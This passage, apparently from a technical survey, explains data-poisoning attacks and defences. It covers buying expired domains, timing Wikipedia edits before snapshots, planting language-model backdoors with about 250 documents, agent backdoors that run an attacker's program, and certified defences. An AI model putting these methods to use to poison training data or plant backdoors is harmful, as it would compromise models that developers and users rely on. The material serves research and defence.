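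The 79% average is much higher than the 26% in the table, probably in part because the attacker in Xu and colleagues' experiment knew the network's design. The 26% is an average over three designs, and the attacker had access to only one of them.

### What the attacker needs to know

Security researchers usually describe attackers by their access to the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model fully, a black-box attacker as one who can only send it queries, and a grey-box attacker as one who has partial knowledge. A poisoner's success also depends on the other training data, the training procedure and the labels.

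| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of other training data | Training procedure | Labels on poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary spam | General type | The language | Victim retrains on incoming mail | Correct |
| Poisoned SVM | Full | Full | Attacker knows it | Attacker chooses |
| Single-image feature collision | Full, except the new final layer | None | Victim trains only the final layer | Correct |
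| *BadNets* | Full | Full | Attacker controls it | Attacker chooses |
| Xu and colleagues' tests | Design only | Full | Attacker knows it | Correct |

Attacks can be much more successful when the attacker knows the model. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time on a known network and 8.5% on unknown ones. Feature collision has this weakness because different networks compute different features, so two images that match in one may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack to address this. The attacker can look for poisoned images that work on several networks at once, but the low scores in the unknown-network column show that this had limited success when attacks were tested under common rules.

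Shafahi and colleagues thought it realistic to assume that an attacker fully knows the layers that compute features, because many developers build on the same few public networks. This argument applies to transfer learning with fixed layers, but not to a company that trains its own network from scratch.

Attackers may find it easier to approximate the training data than to manage without knowing the exact target. Biggio and colleagues suggested that an attacker without the real training set could collect a similar one, and the newsgroup word list served as a similar substitute against SpamBayes. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target image was flipped left to right. An attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car would face far greater variation in angle and light.

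An attacker who knows the whole training procedure may still not know the random choices made during training, such as the network's starting weights. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) treat attackers who know these choices separately from those who don't, because different guarantees hold against them.

Barreno and colleagues recommended that defenders assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which is standard practice in computer security. They also doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much, since an attacker who understands the task can often guess much of what the data contains.

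## Poisoning language models through their training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that strangers wrote. Pretraining, the first stage of their training, uses a huge collection of documents, much of it from the web. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Each token is the label for the tokens before it, so anyone who gets a document into the collection controls both its inputs and its labels. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

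### How outsiders can reach the training data

Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker can change some of the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do this to datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. Many collections of captioned images contain only captions and web addresses, because distributing the images themselves would be too expensive or infringe copyright. Each developer who uses such a collection downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain name in the list has expired, anyone can buy it and supply different images. For $60, an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of the images in either of two collections with more than 400 million images each.

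Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each dataset, returned only error messages, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of one dataset, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, caused the trained model to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

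Attackers can also poison training text through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve any vandalism present when an article is copied. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a false edit to land just before the copy. About a third of corrections took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, leaving aside obstacles such as account bans. Their median estimate for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

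After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which works like a fingerprint. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. This check stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also rejects images that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes. The researchers also advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order or to hold each snapshot back while editors checked it. Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the study reports no change to the procedure.

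Hashes can't help if the data are already false when the maintainer first collects them. An attacker could post comments on other people's web pages, for instance. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such comments would end up in a training set. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of a public pretraining dataset. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of 0.13% for a page chosen at random. A real attacker might succeed less often, because the study used saved copies of pages and did not test websites' protections against automated posting. Inserting text through advertisements failed because the extracted text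 did not include them.

Outsiders have less access to fine-tuning data, but contractors often supply it, and an attacker could be one of them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which is mainly about a defence, cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised a model's rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. People who rate a model's answers can also poison it by rating bad answers highly. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor this way in 2023 by corrupting the preference data used in the last stage of training.

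### How many documents an attacker needs

Larger models are pretrained on larger datasets, so they would be harder to poison if an attacker needed a fixed share of the text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker 0.1% of the tokens, which would be 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

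They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. They normally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half that amount and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

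Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to produce a model that writes nonsense after the trigger but otherwise behaves normally. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 100 means that the typical token had a probability of about 1%. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

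| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The perplexity figures are approximate readings from a chart by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was

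250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were even closer together, with final rises of about 355 to 460.

A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The number needed rose when many poisoned examples fell into the same training update. When every example in each update was poisoned, the backdoor needed about four updates of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,100 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

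They also tested fine-tuning, with a more harmful goal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot model, to refuse dangerous requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The curve they fitted to the results implies an increase of only three or four. With datasets of the same sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the largest dataset, 90 examples are less than 0.1% of the data. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

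These numbers are small enough that writing the poisoned text is no longer the hard part. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any document into the dataset, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments, or about 6,300 pages if they tried only those with comment sections.

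But 250 comments are not equivalent to the 250 documents in the experiment, because the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than 1,680 tokens. Nonsense is also easier to remove than a plausible claim. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the signal from nonsense attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about companies and products.

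### Why a low average error does not rule out a backdoor

The bound on a classifier's error under malicious noise is η/(1 − η), where η is the corruption rate. For the largest dataset, this is only 0.00016%. Language models are not classifiers of this kind, but even a guarantee this strong would not rule out a backdoor, because it limits only the average error on ordinary inputs.

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary documents. If a model fails on every input containing the trigger, these failures contribute one in a billion to its average error, about 1/1,600 of the bound. But once the model is in use, the attacker can put the trigger into as many inputs as needed. This breaks the bound's assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the clean training data.

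The rarity of triggers also helps to explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. To change how the spam filter classified newsletters, the adversary had to supply as many false ones as there were genuine ones. For inputs that make up a share p of n genuine examples, this takes about pn false examples, a number that grows with the dataset. A trigger that never occurs in genuine text, like the white square in the digit images, has p = 0. The attacker then has no genuine examples to outnumber and needs only some number k that is large enough for the model to learn the pattern. As a rough rule, the attack therefore takes

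the larger of pn and k

poisoned examples. If p is one in a million and k is 250, the size of the dataset begins to matter only above 250 million documents. Theory doesn't supply the value of k, which depends on the model, the behaviour and the training method. It may even fall as models grow, since larger models can learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues think this may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

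The effect of poison without a trigger can also depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training text, if there is little genuine text about its subject. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company, such as a car maker, over a competitor. They reported their results by share, but the shift in the models' preferences, measured before fine-tuning, follows the number of poisoned tokens more closely.

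| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran a model with the language-switching backdoor through eight standard tests, and its accuracy on each was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Zhang and colleagues compared models' answers to prompts without the trigger, and could not use perplexity to distinguish models with a backdoor that produces nonsense from clean ones.

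### Whether the poison survives later training

A backdoor from pretraining is little use to an attacker if fine-tuning erases it. Souly and colleagues measured their nonsense backdoor without fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues had already tested several attacks after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless conversations and trained them to prefer the better of two answers.

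Three of their four attacks survived. In one, a trigger made some models answer every prompt with nonsense. In another, a trigger made models with more than 1 billion parameters reveal more of their confidential instructions than clean models did under a handcrafted attack. The third had no trigger and made models favour particular products or false facts. The fourth was a backdoor for obtaining answers to harmful requests. Safety training removed it, although the trigger still often made the models' answers incoherent. The nonsense backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, little more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

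Souly and colleagues found that later training could remove their language-switching backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, longer training of this kind cut it almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to train against. Hubinger and others reported in 2024 that some backdoors persist through safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which few outsiders could do.

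In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. Their models worked as agents that could run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then trained the models on clean conversations, safety preferences and command-line tasks.

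One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that a particular company's computers might contain, so the victim's own request could activate it. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

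| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower, but an attacker whose trigger reaches many users gets many attempts. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their general abilities matched those of clean models.

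The attack worked much better when the poison was written as ordinary prose. The results in the table come from documents that state, as a technical manual might, that the trigger calls for the command. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, the attack's success rate in the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the file path and from 10.5% to zero for the rare string. They suggest that later training easily replaces a learned style of reply but does not correct a false fact. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out than an obvious transcript of an attack.

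A poisoning rate of 0.1% would require an attacker to write about 500,000 documents, so Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, compared with 20% in a matching run at the 0.1% rate. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce nonsense. The harmful command therefore seems much harder to plant in a lasting way than nonsense. But each of the low rates had only one run, and the results are noisy: a higher rate, 0.01%, did slightly worse than the 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues did not report a similar test for the file path, which was by far the more effective trigger.

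They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in every comparison. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned their models. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison shifted the preferences of their smallest and largest models by about 19 points. Afterwards, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. The findings may differ because the poison taught different kinds of behaviour. Fine-tuning conversations include many ordinary questions and answers, which could weaken a bias about companies, but nothing that resembles a secret trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack on confidential instructions, but found no clear effect of size for the other attacks.

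All these models are small by current standards. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would need 10 trillion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would supply about one token in 24 million. Souly and colleagues leave open whether so few would still be enough, and whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of the most advanced models to steal data. Hu and colleagues' results with 2,500 documents support that caution for small models, but success rose with model size, so the caution may not hold for large ones.

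## Guarantees for a single targeted prediction

A low average error doesn't protect any particular prediction. A loan applicant who can alter some of a bank's training data has no interest in the bank's overall accuracy, only in one decision. To study such attacks, theorists let the adversary see the test case before corrupting the data:

1. The adversary chooses the distribution of examples.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one test case from it.
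3. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to a share η of the training examples.
4. The learner receives the altered training set, but not the test case, and returns a rule.
5. The learner wins if the rule labels the test case correctly.

The learner's error is now the probability of losing this game. The game is essentially the one for nasty noise, except that the adversary knows the test case.

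### What the adversary gains from knowing the test case

Suppose ten unusual senders each account for 1% of all mail, and a filter can only learn whether a sender's mail is spam from that sender's past messages. With η at 1%, an adversary can relabel every training message from one sender. An adversary who doesn't know the test case has to choose which senders to attack in advance, and can't push a good learner's error much above 2%, the limit for nasty noise. One who knows the test case can see who sent it and relabel that sender's training messages. The adversary can therefore cause an error on any message from the ten senders, so the error can reach 10%.

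Rules that treat the ten senders separately have a VC dimension (d) of 10, so the error in this example is dη. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best guaranteed error is of order dη in general. If the class contains a perfect rule, some learner keeps the error below 42dη, and no learner can guarantee less than about dη/32. With d at 10 and η at 0.01%, the best guarantee could be anywhere from 0.003% to 4.2%.

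The learner that achieves the upper bound splits the training set into about 7ηn parts of 1/(7η) examples each, trains a rule on each part and takes a majority vote. The adversary can change ηn examples, so it can affect about one part in seven, or at most one in six after rounding. A rule trained on a clean part has an expected error of at most 7dη. The chance that a sixth or more of the clean rules would misclassify the test case is therefore at most six times that, or 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even after the corruption, so the majority is right.

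More data doesn't lower this error, because the number of examples the adversary can corrupt grows with the training set. Gao and colleagues showed in 2021 that the error goes to zero if the corrupted share shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

### The poisoned coin problem

Often no rule can predict every label correctly. Some people mark a shop's newsletter as spam and others don't, so its label is like a coin toss. In the poisoned coin problem, the adversary picks the coin's probability of heads, p. The learner has to predict a toss after seeing n earlier ones, but the adversary already knows how that toss will land and can change a share η of the earlier ones. Without an adversary, the learner should predict the more common side, and its error approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p. The excess error is any error above that.

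A majority vote over all the tosses fails badly. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. If the next toss will be heads, an adversary with η = 1% can turn 100 heads into tails, which raises the chance of a wrong prediction from 50% to about 98%. A longer record increases the error further, because one side's lead typically grows as √n while the number of tosses the adversary can change grows as n.

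Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. As the coin's probability of heads, p, rises from 0 to 1, a sensible learner goes from always predicting tails to always predicting heads. Its probability of predicting heads changes continuously, so at some p it is exactly one half, and the adversary chooses a coin with that p. By a theorem of Talagrand, nearly every sequence of tosses is then within roughly √n changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction, so the adversary can almost always force a mistake.

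A deterministic learner can still keep its error below a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term of order dη. The constant must be at least 2, so the bound is useful when the best rule errs 1% of the time but not when it errs nearly half the time.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that a randomised learner can do much better. It picks s of the tosses at random and predicts whichever side is more common among them. The best s balances two costs:

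- A small sample measures the coin's bias imprecisely. Its majority is unreliable when p is within about 1/√s of one half, and predicting the wrong side of such a coin adds up to about 1/√s to the error.
- The adversary has changed about ηs of the chosen tosses, while one side typically leads by about √s. The changes therefore decide the majority with a probability of about ηs/√s, or η√s.

The two error terms are equal when s = 1/η, where each is √η. With η at 1% and a sample of 101 tosses, the adversary can raise the error on a fair coin only from 50% to about 58%.

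No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When η is 1%, a learner that does well without an adversary must nearly always predict tails when p is 0.4 and heads when p is 0.6. That range splits into ten steps of 0.02. The probability of predicting heads rises by almost 100 points across them, so it rises by almost 10 points or more in at least one step. The adversary picks a coin in the middle of that step. If the next toss will be heads, the adversary changes 1% of the tosses to make the coin look like one at the lower end of the step. If the next toss will be tails, the adversary makes it look like one at the upper end. This adds half the rise, or about 5 points, to the learner's error. In general there are about 1/√η steps, so the excess error is of order √η.

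With d inputs, each with its own coin, the adversary can use its whole budget on the coin for the targeted input. That coin supplies only 1/d of the data, so the corruption rate among its examples is dη and the excess error is of order √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, this rate is optimal for every class of VC dimension d. If dη is 1%, its square root is 10%, so targeted attacks do far more damage when labels are uncertain. The constants are again too large for practical use. Even when dη is one in a million, the proved upper bound on the excess error is 53%.

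An adversary who can see the learner's random choices can defeat simple sampling, because they know which 101 tosses count and can use all 100 changes on them. Chornomaz and colleagues found a way to use random bits that is safe even if the adversary sees them. The learner calculates the probability that the sampling method would predict heads, given the tosses it received. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is no greater than that probability.

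In the example, the adversary can move the probability between about 42% and 58%. If r is below 0.42, the learner predicts heads whatever the adversary does, and if r is above 0.58, it predicts tails. When the next toss will be heads, the learner is wrong only if r is above 0.42, so its error is 58%, as before. For any given r, the learner is deterministic and has a tipping point, but the adversary couldn't place the coin at that point because it had to choose the coin before the learner drew r.

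### Partition and vote

These rates describe the worst case over all distributions. A user may also want to know how far to trust one prediction of a real network. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a method that attaches a certificate to each prediction, meaning a number of training examples that anyone can change without changing that prediction:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash, assigns each training example to one of many parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of parts.
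2. A separate model learns from each part.
3. To classify an input, the models vote, and the most common answer wins.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting one example can't move others to different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds. Inserting or deleting one example then affects one part, one model and at most one vote.

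Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that an image shows a dog and not a cat. Each vote that switches narrows the lead by two, so 20 switches produce a tie. A fixed order of the classes settles ties. If it favours "dog", the certificate is 20 insertions or deletions, and if it favours "cat", 19. In general, the certificate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down, with one extra vote for the runner-up if it would win a tie. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate of 20 covers ten altered images.

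The defender can calculate the certificate from data that may already be corrupt. If the received data differ from the clean data by at most 20 insertions and deletions, training on the clean data would have produced the same prediction. The certificate still applies if the image contains a backdoor trigger, but it guarantees only the prediction that clean models would have made for that same image, trigger included.

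The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The certificates are medians, so at least half of the test images were classified correctly and had a certificate at least this large. The times are for training the models one after another on one graphics processor, though many could be trained at once.

| Images | What the attacker may change | Parts | Accuracy | Certificate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
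| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Anything | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | Anything | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Anything | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |
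| German traffic signs | Anything | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 | 5.2 hours |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so a large one requires many models that each learn from little data. When a dataset of digits is split into 3,000 parts, each model sees about 20 images and is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. With 1,000 parts, each model sees about 50 images and is right 23% of the time, which is too low for voting to correct.

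When the attacker may change anything, the best median certificate for CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images to attack a network trained end to end, and later comparisons let the attacker alter 1% of the images. The vote might still withstand attacks of these sizes, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

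The certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then trust the images and use all of them to train one shared feature-extraction network without labels. Only the small final classifier for each part uses labels. The training times for these rows exclude the shared network. This guarantee does not cover clean-label poisoning, which alters images.

A certificate protects a prediction against a fixed number of corrupted examples, rather than a share of the training data. This matches the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. But a vote would need at least 500 models, each trained on about 1/500 of the text, to guarantee that a prediction would survive 250 inserted documents.

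### Larger certificates from fewer models

The usual certificate assumes that one false label can switch a model's vote, which is pessimistic when each model learns from thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many false labels it takes to switch each vote, and then the fewest needed to overturn the result. In the 70 to 30 example, an attacker has to switch 21 votes if ties favour "dog". If each switch takes at least three false labels, the attacker needs at least 63, and the certificate rises from 20 false labels to 62.

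Such calculations are intractable for most networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used extremely wide ones, whose predictions are close to a weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, an attacker can change a prediction with the fewest flips by flipping the labels that contribute most to it.

On CIFAR-10, their median certificate was 219 false labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data certified some images against up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's method could not certify any image beyond 500. Neither method is clearly better overall, because Levine and Feizi's median of 392 in the table is higher than 219, though they used a different type of classifier and took the median slightly differently. The new certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and cover only false labels.

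Mohgaonkar and colleagues still regard partition-and-vote methods as the state of the art against attackers who can insert and delete examples. These methods include later refinements such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022).

The method needs adjustment when examples are connected. In a social network, one false account can have links to users in many parts and so influence many votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition-and-vote to such data. The hash determines how many parts one false item can reach. If each link or label belongs to exactly one part, a false link or label still affects only one vote.

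### Random labels and differential privacy

Another way to limit an attacker's influence is to add noise deliberately. Randomised smoothing, which Rosenfeld and others applied to training labels in 2020, flips each label with a fixed probability q, trains a model, and takes the most common prediction over many such runs. If an attacker changes one yes-or-no label, the probability of any particular noisy training set changes by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q, because producing that set now requires flipping a label that would otherwise have been left alone, or the reverse.

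If q is 40%, the factor is 1.5. Suppose 90% of the runs predict "dog" and 10% predict "cat". After three false labels, the share for "cat" is at most 10% × 1.5³, or 34%, so "dog" still wins. After four, the bound is 51%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The noise lowers accuracy. Rosenfeld and others used linear models, for which they could calculate the average over all noisy training sets without training thousands of models. According to Levine and Feizi, this method was less than 60% accurate on handwritten digits and could not certify most images against even 200 false labels. Their label-only method was 93.9% accurate on the same digits, with a median certificate of 645 false labels. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 175 for smoothing and 392 for partition-and-vote. Adding noise to the images instead of the labels has given much weaker results. In one test with 13,007 images of digits,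 the largest certificate covered a total change of two pixels across the whole training set.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example in a similar way. Dwork and others introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples. A randomised learner has privacy level ε (ε is not an error level here) if replacing any one training example changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

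The factors multiply when several examples change. If a mistake has probability p on clean data, then after k changed examples its probability is at most

p × e^(kε).

With p at 1% and ε at 0.1, the probability of the mistake is at most 2.7% after 10 changes, 7.4% after 20 and 55% after 40. With 47 or more changes, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Unlike a vote margin, this guarantee applies equally to every input, and it covers any kind of change to an example. A smaller ε strengthens the guarantee but requires more randomness, which makes the learner less accurate.

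Chornomaz and colleagues used the exponential mechanism, a tool from differential privacy, to extend their result from coins to general classes. For a finite class H, the learner picks each rule h with probability proportional to e^(−tL(h)), where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Corrupting a share η of the examples changes each L(h) by at most η, so each rule's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(tη). The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so each rule's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη).

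A larger t favours accurate rules more strongly but also gives the adversary more influence. The expected loss from picking imperfect rules is at most ln|H|/t, and the loss from the adversary's influence is of order tη. These two losses balance when t = √(ln|H|/η), which gives an excess error of order √(η·ln|H|), with the same square root as in the coin problem. For an infinite class, the learner first builds a finite list of representative rules from a random sample small enough that it probably contains no corrupted examples.

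### Stable predictions and correct ones

A vote margin or a privacy level limits how far an attacker can change a prediction, but the prediction may be wrong even without an attack. For example, poisoning can't affect a spam filter that labels every message legitimate regardless of its training data, but that filter misses all spam.

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) designed learners that return a label and a corruption level η for each input. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the hypothesis class contains the correct rule and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training set.

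The learner runs ERM twice, once over the rules that label the input positive and once over those that label it negative, and returns the label from the rule that fits the training set better. The correct rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, so the returned label can be wrong only if the number of corrupted examples is at least the number of examples the worse-fitting rule disagrees with.

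Take 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 100 for each number of suspicious words from 1 to 10, where messages with six or more suspicious words are spam. For a new message with nine suspicious words, the best rule that calls it spam has a threshold of 6 and fits every label. The best rule that calls it legitimate has a threshold of 10 and disagrees with 400 labels. The learner therefore certifies the label "spam" for corruption of up to 399 messages, or 39.9%. A new message with six suspicious words is closer to the boundary. A threshold of 7 calls it legitimate and disagrees with only 100 labels, so the certified level is 9.9%.

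Suppose an attacker marks 60 of the six-word training messages as legitimate. The correct threshold disagrees with 60 labels and a threshold of 7 with only 40, so the learner wrongly classifies a new six-word message as legitimate. It certifies that prediction only for corruption of up to 5.9% of the training data, and the attacker has corrupted 6%, so the guarantee is not violated. The user still has to judge how much corruption is plausible.

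Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with this kind of guarantee can certify more inputs. The reason is the same as for the 2η limit under nasty noise. Suppose a second rule labels the test input differently from the correct rule, and the two disagree on at most a fraction 2η of the training examples. The adversary can then make the data look the same whichever rule is correct.

The share of inputs this excludes depends on the class and the distribution. For halfspaces through the centre of a ball, with n attributes and inputs spread evenly over the ball, the uncertified share is at most about π√n × 2η. With nine attributes, a large training set and 1% corruption, the learner can certify over 80% of inputs. At 3% corruption, the guaranteed share falls to about 43%. An adversary who stays within the stated corruption level can't make the learner certify a wrong label, but may be able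 to make it withhold a certificate for a chosen input.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the class containing the correct rule. If no rule in the class is perfect, Balcan and colleagues can promise only that wherever the learner errs, every rule with a low error would err too. A very flexible class is more likely to contain the correct rule, but if it can fit the training set perfectly while giving a new input either label, the learner can never certify that input. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) addresses this problem.

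Blum and Saless therefore add an assumption about how complex the correct rule can be. For inputs on a line, one of their measures counts how often a rule switches between positive and negative. Suppose the training set has no messages with nine suspicious words, and a threshold of 6 fits all the messages it does have. That rule switches once. A rule that classifies messages with nine suspicious words as legitimate would have to switch three times to fit the same data. The learner can then certify that a message with nine suspicious words is spam, provided that the training set contains no poison and the correct rule has fewer than three switches. If the attacker may have added up to a given number of examples, the learner also considers rules that disagree with up to that many labels, which can lower the complexity limit under which the certificate holds.

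Rerunning ERM for every new input would be too slow for most systems. For some classes and complexity measures, Blum and Saless gave algorithms that reuse earlier calculations to certify a new input much faster than retraining would.

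## Finding and removing poison in neural network training

In most practical defences, a developer trains one network on all the data, rather than splitting it among many models that vote, and tries to find the poison or undo its effects. The developer can do this before, during or after training.

### Screening data before training

A provenance record lists each example's source, collection date and hash. If a source turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the record to remove everything that came from it, including examples that look harmless. The record can't show that a source is honest. Carlini and colleagues prompted some maintainers to publish image hashes, which are a limited form of provenance record because they don't show who made an image.

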